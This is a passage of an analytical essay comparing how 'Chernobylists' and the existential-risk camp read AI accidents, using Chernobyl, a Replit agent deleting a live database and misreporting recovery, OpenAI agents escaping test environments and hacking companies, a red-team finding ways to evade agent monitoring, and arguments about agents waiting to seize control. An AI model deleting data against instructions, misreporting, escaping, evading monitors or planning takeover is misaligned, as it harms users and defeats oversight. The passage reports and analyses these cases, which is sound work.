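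Within five months of the explosion, governments also agreed on a treaty that requires countries to report any accident whose radiation might cross a border. The Soviet Union had said nothing in public for more than two days, and a Swedish power station detected the fallout first. Other changes took longer. In 1989, plant operators founded an association to inspect one another's stations. An international convention on nuclear safety followed in 1994, eight years after the explosion, and it has no penalties for countries that break it. The three undamaged reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last one ran until December 2000.

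These reforms probably helped. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette collected data on 174 nuclear accidents for *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) and found that the yearly rate of costly accidents per reactor fell significantly after Chernobyl. But the costliest accident, at Fukushima in Japan, happened 25 years later.

The reaction also did harm. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990. Many other countries built fewer than they had planned and burned more fossil fuel. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang estimate that the resulting air pollution caused the loss of about 318 million years of expected life worldwide. The figure is very uncertain because nobody can know how many reactors countries would otherwise have built. But even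 a tenth of it would be far more than the usual estimates of the life lost to the radiation.

This history partly supports both sides of the argument over Shah's interview. People learned from Chernobyl, but they had ignored smaller failures that revealed the same flaws. Fear also doesn't reliably lead people to fix the right problem. The control rod flaw was specific to one Soviet design, but Italy closed reactors that didn't have it. After a blackout caused by AI, governments might sensibly ban AI controllers on power grids but do nothing about the greater danger from training more capable agents.

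### Three AI failures and what followed

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database and then incorrectly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly. Within days, the company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent's mistake in a development database wouldn't destroy live data.

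This incident fits Shah's argument, since the victim noticed at once, the cause was easy to find, and the company stood to lose customers if it did nothing. The fix was also good engineering in Leveson's sense, because it limited the damage without requiring a perfectly obedient agent.

The OpenAI incident of 2026 went less well. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents first broke out of their test environments in May, became very active online in June and started hacking other companies in July. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. OpenAI didn't disclose the incident until the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

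The first escapes came more than two months before the public disclosure. Once people had the evidence, it was unusually good. Thompson (2026) explains in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages describing what they were doing and often why. Investigators can't count on getting such a record next time, since a later model may write less or tailor its messages to whoever might read them.

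METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, but by October it was monitoring all such runs for its most capable models. This fixes a real weakness at the stage of training where many of the problems the X-risk camp fears would begin. It doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out, or show whether later ones will.

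Oddly, the Anthropic researcher's public resignation triggered the political response. Thompson describes dozens of politicians around the world calling for new AI safety rules after it, in September. The escape of the 1,200 agents certainly added to the alarm, but a named person with a grievance made a better news story. By then, AI executives were asking for restraint themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that they wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose it on everyone. In October, Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

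Waymo's freeway incidents in November 2026 drew the quickest official response of the three. Several of its driverless cars drove into a stretch of road closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that one still had no fix.

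A Chernobylist would like to see regulators everywhere who can take cars off the freeway before anyone dies. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 also found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. But this was the second time in 2026 that the company had paused its freeway service, so the first pause had not solved every problem. Several cars also made the same mistake at the same closure, which human drivers rarely do, even though they make more mistakes overall. An average over 270 million miles is little help in judging the risk from a rare situation that confuses the whole fleet.

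The three cases suggest that repairs come fastest when the harm is visible, one company is clearly responsible, and someone outside it can tell it to stop. Regulators knew which road the Waymo cars were on, but for two months hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew that its agents were on the internet.

### Counting accidents

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey that uses the database, counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. This 55 percent rise can't show whether AI became more dangerous.

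Use of AI also grew enormously. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55 percent rise in incidents would mean that the rate per use had fallen by more than a fifth. Waymo can divide its crashes by the miles its cars drive, but nobody has a comparable total for chatbots and agents. A deepfake of a politician and a fatal car crash may also each be one entry in the database, and many entries concern people who misused AI rather than systems that failed.

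The larger problem is that some incidents never enter the database. It depends largely on news reports and on people who submit them, so it favours events that are dramatic, public and reported in English. Stokes's faulty medical model could kill more people than any accident in the database without ever appearing there. Companies may not disclose embarrassing failures, although some laws now require them to report serious ones. Earlier coverage can also skew the record, because a journalist who has just written about one rogue agent will probably look harder for a second.

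Even a public failure may not have a clear cause. In *AI #195* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted another rise in computer incidents in mid-November 2026. He wrote, with some sarcasm, that in most of them the public was assured that there had been no cyberattack and that either AI had merely overloaded the system or engineers had crashed it while rushing to install security patches. If that was true, AI still helped cause the failures, but a database might list them as ordinary outages or leave them out.

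### How many small accidents come before a big one?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that deaths from AI accidents follow a power law. In a power law, large events are rarer than small ones by a fixed proportion at every scale. If an accident has killed at least *a* people, the chance that it has killed at least *b* is

(a ÷ b)^α

where the exponent α sets how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. The chance that an accident that kills at least 1,000 people kills at least a billion then depends heavily on the exponent:

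exponent 0.5: (1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000)^0.5 = 1 in 1,000

exponent 1: (1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000)^1 = 1 in 1,000,000

Either way, the world would very probably get plenty of warning. With the exponent of 0.5, people could expect about a thousand accidents that killed at least a thousand people for each one that killed a billion, and about 30 of the thousand would kill more than a million.

The same numbers also show why someone could accept all this and still worry most about the largest accidents. Suppose no accident can kill more than a billion people. With an exponent of 0.5, accidents in this group would kill about 2 million people on average, and half of that average would come from the one accident in a thousand that reached the limit. With an exponent of 1, the average would be about 15,000 deaths, and accidents that reached the limit would account for only 7 percent of it. A Chernobylist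 and someone in the X-risk camp could therefore spend their money very differently even if they disagreed only about the exponent.

No one knows whether a power law applies to AI accidents, or what its exponent would be. Wheatley and his colleagues found an exponent of about 0.55 for the cost of nuclear accidents after Three Mile Island, close to the more worrying of the two examples. They also found that the very largest accidents were worse than this power law predicts, which they attribute to a separate process in which an accident amplifies itself. Fukushima alone accounted for 60 percent of the total cost of the accidents in their data.

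A power law fitted to small accidents can predict large ones only if the same process produces both. An agent that waits until it can succeed breaks this assumption. A faulty grid controller fails whenever it meets weather it can't handle, but a patient agent chooses when to act. If it does nothing suspicious until it has a 95 percent chance of taking control, there would be only a 5 percent chance that its first attempt fails and serves as a warning. Earlier accidents might include many blackouts and deleted databases, or almost none, but either way they wouldn't show how close the takeover was.

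Some dangers have no smaller version that could give warning, even when nobody is hiding anything. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists had to work out on paper whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because no smaller experiment could reach the same temperatures. MIRI's "first critical try" argument is that superintelligence is this kind of danger.

But to wait for a good opportunity, an agent has to judge its chances accurately, keep the same goal for months, avoid giving itself away and expect that waiting will improve its position. An agent whose developers plan to replace it in three months might do better to act at once with a 20 percent chance of success than to wait for a chance that will go to its successor. With many agents of varying ability, some would probably try too early and fail. The OpenAI agents of 2026 didn't wait, and they discussed their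 plans in messages that people could read.

The X-risk camp should therefore also expect some warning shots, mostly from incompetent or impatient agents. But developers might respond by training away only the attempts they can see, leaving the hidden ones in place.

### The doomed rock climber

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne take this worry further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), arguing that safety measures may make AI more dangerous. They give the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't stop her from falling but will let her climb higher first, so she'll break her neck instead of a few bones.

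Their argument about AI has the same form. It starts from the premise that some serious failure, defined as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so they raise the expected power of the system that fails. Since people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't add safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers who find the conclusion absurd to say which premise is false.

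The argument depends heavily on its first premise, in which Cappelen and colleagues assume that a safety measure can delay a failure but never prevent it altogether. Suppose that the damage from a failure doubles with every year of progress, starting from 1 unit. A failure after three years does 8 units of damage, while one delayed until the fifth year does 32. A measure that only delays the failure therefore does more harm than good. But if the measure also prevents the failure altogether in more than three quarters of cases, the expected damage falls below 8 and the measure is worth having.

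They defend the assumption by arguing that safety can't keep up with power. Every safeguard depends on fallible people or machines, such as a regulator or an off switch. Near-perfect safety also takes very precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. If developers use AI to improve safety, safety and the capacity for harm may stay roughly level, but the capacity for harm will sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can make AI perfectly safe forever, but they don't show that a failure on the scale of 10,000 deaths is certain. Developers who doubted their safeguards could also stop making the systems more powerful.

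Another reply is that people could limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think that nets have the same weaknesses as other safeguards, and that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did. She might then get higher and still come to less harm. Much of what engineers recommend for AI resembles the handles more than the chalk. Separating Replit's databases, for example, prevents some mistakes and makes others less harmful.

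The reply closest to Shah's is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, so repeating the climb doesn't help. This answer is the weakest part of the paper, because someone who has seen a climber fall can change the next climb or call it off. In a footnote, they call the idea that a severe first failure would end all climbing for good somewhat naive, but admit that they have no conclusive argument against it.

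They also consider the objection that someone who thinks catastrophe is coming regardless might still want to prevent the smaller disasters on the way, just as one would save a village from a terrorist even if the next target, a town, could not be saved. They reply that AI that looks safe attracts more money, which could make the catastrophe come sooner.

The argument doesn't justify leaving safeguards out. An early failure helps only if people respond to it well, and the Soviet nuclear industry learned very little from an early failure in 1975. But the argument does apply to one kind of safety work, training that removes the visible signs of a problem and leaves the cause in place. Such training makes the system look ready for more responsibility and prevents the small accidents that might have shown people that it wasn't.

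### Who is waiting for an AI Chernobyl?

Both camps use Chernobyl as an example, as do people with quite different interests in it. Before his June 2026 Guardian article, Russell, who fears a loss of human control, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV about a private conversation with the head of an AI company. The executive thought a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case because it would make governments regulate AI. In Gardels's account, the executive's worse case was that governments never step in and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe follows.

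The executive is anonymous and the story comes only from Russell, so it isn't strong evidence of what the industry thinks. But it is a very pessimistic version of the argument for learning from accidents, because it assumes that mass death is both necessary and sufficient as a warning. Chernobyl only partly supports the assumption that it would be sufficient, because the Convention on Nuclear Safety took eight years.

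Other executives fear the same event for commercial reasons. The Economist reported in March 2026 on their fear of a Chernobyl-style accident, which Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, summarises as a worry that AI will become publicly toxic. He quotes the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who compares such an event to the 1937 Hindenburg fire, which ended public interest in airships. Some executives can therefore see an accident as a threat to the business rather than as a warning. That gives them a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to explain them away.

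Hinton told the Guardian in November that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Hinton meant an AI-powered attack on an energy system, causing a power failure severe enough to bring down the financial system. Hinton thought the world could recover from it, and that it would make leaders other than Donald Trump take notice. His example combines the two camps' fears. A Chernobylist would expect this kind of damage, in which a power failure spreads to everything connected to the supply, but the cause is an attack by AI agents acting alone or for malicious people.

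Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book, focus more on why the reactor was so hard to control. The reaction could grow faster than anyone could respond, it fed on itself, and the margin between a useful reactor and an exploding one was narrow. They argue that superintelligence would share these features, and that its builders would understand it far less than Soviet physicists understood uranium. A Chernobylist could agree with nearly all of this and ask for wider margins and slower systems. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that would be enough, because they expect the first accident with a superintelligence to kill the people who would have investigated it, whereas Soviet engineers still had more than a dozen reactors of the same type to repair after Chernobyl.

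## How each camp reads the other

Jon Stokes dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as "sci-fi nonsense" in the same essay that named the Chernobylists. People in the X-risk camp often think anyone who worries mainly about faulty AI systems hasn't noticed where the technology is heading. Each side is right about some of its opponents, but surveys of AI researchers suggest most belong to neither camp.

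### Science fiction, religion and marketing

Some AI researchers share Stokes's view. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) called the rise of a superintelligence that threatens humanity "a well-known Hollywood plotline". Scenarios like the trading agent that copies itself to secret servers do resemble film plots, but the resemblance is little help in judging whether the danger is real. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked other companies, which would also have sounded like a film plot in 2023.

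The complaint is stronger when it concerns evidence. According to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when catastrophe might come. MIRI's figure of more than 90 percent is open to this criticism, but Carlsmith's argument is less so because he published his premises separately and explained why his total might be wrong.

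Other critics compare the X-risk camp to a religion. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) wrote that going to a conference on artificial general intelligence as a sceptic was like attending "a church service for someone else's faith". He judges AI by what systems can do and how people use them, which on this point fits the Chernobylist view. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public discussion of risk, cites a 2023 Washington Post article in which critics said the camp's claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

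This criticism also has some merit. The X-risk camp has its own forums, funders and vocabulary, and Carlsmith worried that he had spent too much time among people who were unusually afraid of AI. But its members also make testable predictions. They expected capable agents to game their grading and resist being shut down, and researchers have since found examples of both. The Post's article also called the danger "purely hypothetical", but a warning can be sound before any harm has occurred, as the engineers' warning was on the night before Challenger's last launch.

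The most cynical theory is that warnings about existential risk are marketing. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* begins in 1953, when American cigarette executives decided to answer evidence against their product by asking for more research. It argues that AI executives have found a different strategy, which is to warn about existential risk. A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful.

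A commercial motive may explain some of what AI companies do. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all endorsed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept building AI. That motive doesn't explain the X-risk camp well, because Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for many years before there was a product to sell, and MIRI wants governments to stop the companies. A commercial motive also doesn't make a warning false. Cigarette executives had one too, and it led them to deny a real danger.

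### Out of date, or fooled by an adversary

The X-risk camp usually complains that sceptics don't follow AI closely enough. The AI Futures Project made a version of this complaint when it argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had underestimated how capable AI would become and how quickly people would adopt it. Sarah Constantin's retraction seems to support the complaint.

A forecasting tournament provides a better test than individual cases. In 2022, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters were generally much less worried about AI than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. AI systems reached gold-medal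 level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 percent, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

The less worried group underestimated AI progress more, but the experts underestimated it too, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate people were and how much existential risk they expected. A poor record of forecasting AI progress is a reason to distrust someone's timeline, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about whether AI will turn against people.

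The complaint also doesn't apply very well to Chernobylists. They expect AI to be good enough for companies to put it in control rooms, and faster progress makes this more likely. Someone who thinks AI is useless has no reason to fear it there.

The X-risk camp's other complaint is that Chernobylists mistake an adversary for a malfunction, a point the AI Futures Project makes with its comparison to an intelligence agency. The complaint is correct for a capable agent that wants to deceive its owners, because a thousand clean test results from such an agent may mean nothing.

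Treating the system as an adversary is less useful for most of the failures so far. Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes would have wasted time looking for a motive in the software instead of finding the bad sensor. Even when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, part of the cause was that someone had connected a test to the internet by mistake. People who assume too early that a system is an adversary may overlook a simple fault that is easier to fix.

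### The argument over "accident"

The camps also misunderstand each other because they use the same words differently. When Paul Christiano warned his Toronto audience about "an AI accident", he meant a takeover, but a safety engineer might have pictured a blackout.

AI researchers often divide the dangers of AI into accidents, which are unintended, and misuse, which is deliberate. The AI researcher David Krueger criticized this division in early 2023 in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. He expected a catastrophe to come from reckless companies that keep most of the profit from AI while everyone shares the risk. He argued that calling this an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses the developers, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted the harm, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger preferred to call the risk "structural",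 like climate change, because it comes from incentives that push many people to be less careful than they should be.

Several readers disagreed about whether "accident" implies that nobody is to blame. One pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. This reader thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or company did anything wrong. Another noted that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. A third said that in aviation an accident is simply an unplanned and undesired loss, and recalled that Nancy Leveson defines it roughly this way. One reader agreed with Krueger, reporting that road safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault.

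Another reader replied that the main problem with "accident" is that it "sounds minor". People use the word for a broken plate, so it seems absurd to use it for the end of humanity. The reader also doubted that "recklessness" would be better, because researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for someone else, and the discussion would shift from the AI to the researchers' state of mind.

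Some readers wanted to keep the distinction, whatever people called it. One kept meeting newcomers who thought the fear was that a person would use AI to kill everyone, even after they had been told many times that the fear was of AI doing so against its makers' wishes. Another would count it as an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of his own AI, since his intentions would no longer affect the outcome. But a reader who defended the word admitted that some cases fit neither category, such as a war in which both sides' AI systems do what their owners want and humanity dies in the crossfire.

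Krueger is right that the two categories leave out much of what matters. Chernobyl's designers knew about the flaw in the control rods and hadn't fixed it, which was neither bad luck nor sabotage. But his critics are also right that calling Chernobyl an accident didn't stop the IAEA from criticising the designers, the regulator and the operators.

The two camps can misunderstand each other when they use the word "accident", because it can be unclear whose intentions count. The trading agent's escape is an accident because its owners never wanted it, but the agent planned it. A Chernobylist who hears "accident" may assume there was no plan and recommend better sensors. Someone in the X-risk camp may use the word only to say that the owners meant no harm. It would be clearer to say that the system planned something its owners didn't want.

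The word "safety" causes similar confusion. In the podcast episode *Computer Says Kill*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that the AI industry is redefining and shrinking a long-established field, and replacing its methods with "sham" benchmarks. An engineer in that field would expect evidence of how a "safe" system behaves where people use it. At an AI company, "safe" may describe a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb, or one that won't seek power. *What Is AI Safety?* notes that academics have used the term for speculative work on aligning advanced systems and for technical research on making models robust, while treating bias and privacy as marginal. A company can therefore honestly say that it spends heavily on safety while doing little of what Khlaaf means by it.

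### Do the camps exist?

Most AI researchers don't seem to belong to either camp. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 of them which one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk. In the same survey, 77 percent were concerned about misinformation, 65 percent about the use of personal data without consent and 59 percent about cybercrime (Tech Brew, 2025). Industrial accidents weren't among the top concerns.

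Some of the 97 percent may still think extinction is possible. Half of the researchers whom AI Impacts asked for a probability put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A researcher can believe there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about fake news, perhaps because it is already here. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions were written from the X-risk camp's perspective.

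Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for camps more directly. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds were from academics, 16 percent from people in industry and 9 percent from AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field found two clusters of beliefs, which treat AI either as a "controllable tool" or as an "uncontrollable agent". These are the average scores for the five statements that define the clusters:

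| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
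| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they differ much more on whether people could turn it off. The safety researchers' averages deserve little weight, though. Each average is a multiple of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people, and most of the safety researchers in the survey came from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

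The clusters also overlap. Since 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought people overstate those risks, at least a fifth must have thought both. Someone can reasonably think the X-risk camp exaggerates and still want researchers to take the problem seriously.

Field's explanation for the clusters, which is close to the X-risk camp's usual complaint, is that many experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety and that those who knew least were the least concerned. 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (The 21 percent in the abstract is the share who knew it well or fairly well, though the abstract reads as if it were the share who had heard of it at all.) Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent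 thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

However, the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had the participants read a short passage, which in most cases warned about the dangers of technology, and their views barely changed. One passage can teach only so much, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a Chernobylist could make the same complaint about the X-risk camp.

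A Chernobylist would fit neither cluster, agreeing that AI is a tool but disagreeing that it is easy to control. One participant came close to this view in a written answer, doubting that neural networks would ever produce AGI but warning against using them in the wrong places, such as in direct control of a vehicle. None of Field's nine statements covered accidents with ordinary AI, so the survey can't show how many others shared this view.

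The X-risk camp is also less united than it looks from outside. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviews didn't cover every topic, so the other eight may have agreed with either group. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample lacks some of the most pessimistic people in the field. It also lacks outright sceptics, since the interviewer approached only people who already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously.

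Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the story, had helped prove the 2021 theorem about power-seeking. He argued that language models usually understand what people mean, unlike the literal-minded genies in older arguments, and that an AI would take over only if a person told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 percent. She was more afraid of permanent, extreme inequality, which she put at about 5 percent.

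Gillian Hadfield's scenario begins much as a Chernobylist's would. Banks, courts and other institutions come to depend on AI systems that don't reliably follow social and legal rules. People lose trust in those institutions, as they do in a bank run, and the economy collapses. She thought such a collapse might be hard or even impossible to reverse, in which case faults in ordinary deployed systems would have caused an existential catastrophe without any takeover. Some interviewees also criticised their own field for relying too much on theory, being too insular and putting people off with extreme views, which are milder forms of what outsiders mean when they call it a religion.

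Two other studies examined why people disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI across 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series, from 2018 to 2026. The models broke each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and sorted these into five types: facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

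On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and looked for the premises where the two first conflicted. About 40 percent of these disagreements were about causes and 26 percent about forecasts, while only 19 percent were about present facts and 11 percent about values.

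The study's main example compares Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks people overstate the danger, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Similar questions divide Chernobylists from the X-risk camp, although LeCun is an optimist rather than a Chernobylist. The study also covers only what guests chose to say on one podcast, which may differ from their real reasons. Because each argument appears in many pairs, the 9,182 pairs are much weaker evidence than 9,182 separate debates would be.

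The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project in which 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated 11 people who were very concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff helped to find the concerned participants. Over eight weeks in 2023, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, forecasting and discussion, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

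The two groups hardly changed their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, still more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate. Some of those who became less worried gave reasons unrelated to the discussions, such as politicians' new attention to AI.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments, and both expected powerful AI, so the usual accusations of simple misunderstanding or low expectations of AI don't explain this gap well. The sceptics' median chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 was 90 percent, against 88 percent in the concerned group. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, and the concerned group around 2045. The sceptics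 tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group thought more about what usually happens to animals when a more intelligent species arrives.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. It also gave the example of a sceptic who starts at 1 percent and learns the answer to a question of roughly this quality. A worrying answer, which has a 20 percent chance, raises the sceptic's estimate to about 3.4 percent, and a reassuring one lowers it to about 0.4 percent. This is a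 big change for the sceptic, but most of the disagreement remains.

Some of the sceptics disliked the label. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. The two groups also gave similar odds of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group.

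None of these studies was designed to find a Chernobylist camp, and none did. People who hold the "tool" view, the optimists and the sceptics all worry less about extinction, but they may or may not worry about power grids. The older split between AI ethics and AI safety is easier to see, because it affects who works together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers and found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one side or the other. Nobody has done a similar study of Chernobylists and the X-risk camp, and it would be hard to decide which papers to count because "Chernobylist" mostly describes an opinion.

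### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the X-risk camp often say that it draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. In 2023 Nature published an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A Chernobylist can similarly argue that the X-risk camp draws attention away from preventing accidents, because ministers who spend their time on superintelligence have less time to oversee the inspection of hospital software.

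*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this charge in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about existential risks, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to sound like the New York Times. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause existential and immediate harms, how likely those harms were, and how great their impact would be, though not every experiment included every question.

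As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they slightly raised the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms too. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

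One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). The larger third study found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction.

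Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a statement from the University of Zurich, where she works, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

The caution matters because the experiments measured concern, and people can become more concerned about one risk without becoming less concerned about another. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between hospital software and the most advanced models. Legislators' time and funders' money are limited too. The experiments can't show whether years of warnings about extinction have changed which research gets money or which laws pass, since the participants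 made no such decisions and saw only a few headlines. The immediate risks tested, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, are also closer to the concerns of AI ethicists than to the harms Chernobylists worry about, such as a failed power grid.

Open Philanthropy's large spending on advanced AI doesn't settle the matter either. Without the X-risk camp, some of that money might have gone to safer medical software, but it might also have gone to malaria nets or remained unspent.

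X-risk campaigners may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect such warnings with their own lives. It reports tests of messages on 1,063 people and recommends talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that try to influence public opinion or policy, so they have a professional interest in finding persuasive messages, which need not be about the greatest danger.

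## Where the camps agree and conflict on remedies

Although the two camps disagree about what AI will do, both want AI companies to report failures and let outsiders check their safety claims. They also disagree about how much these measures can achieve, and some dangers that neither camp's usual account covers help show why.

### Dangers that neither camp describes well

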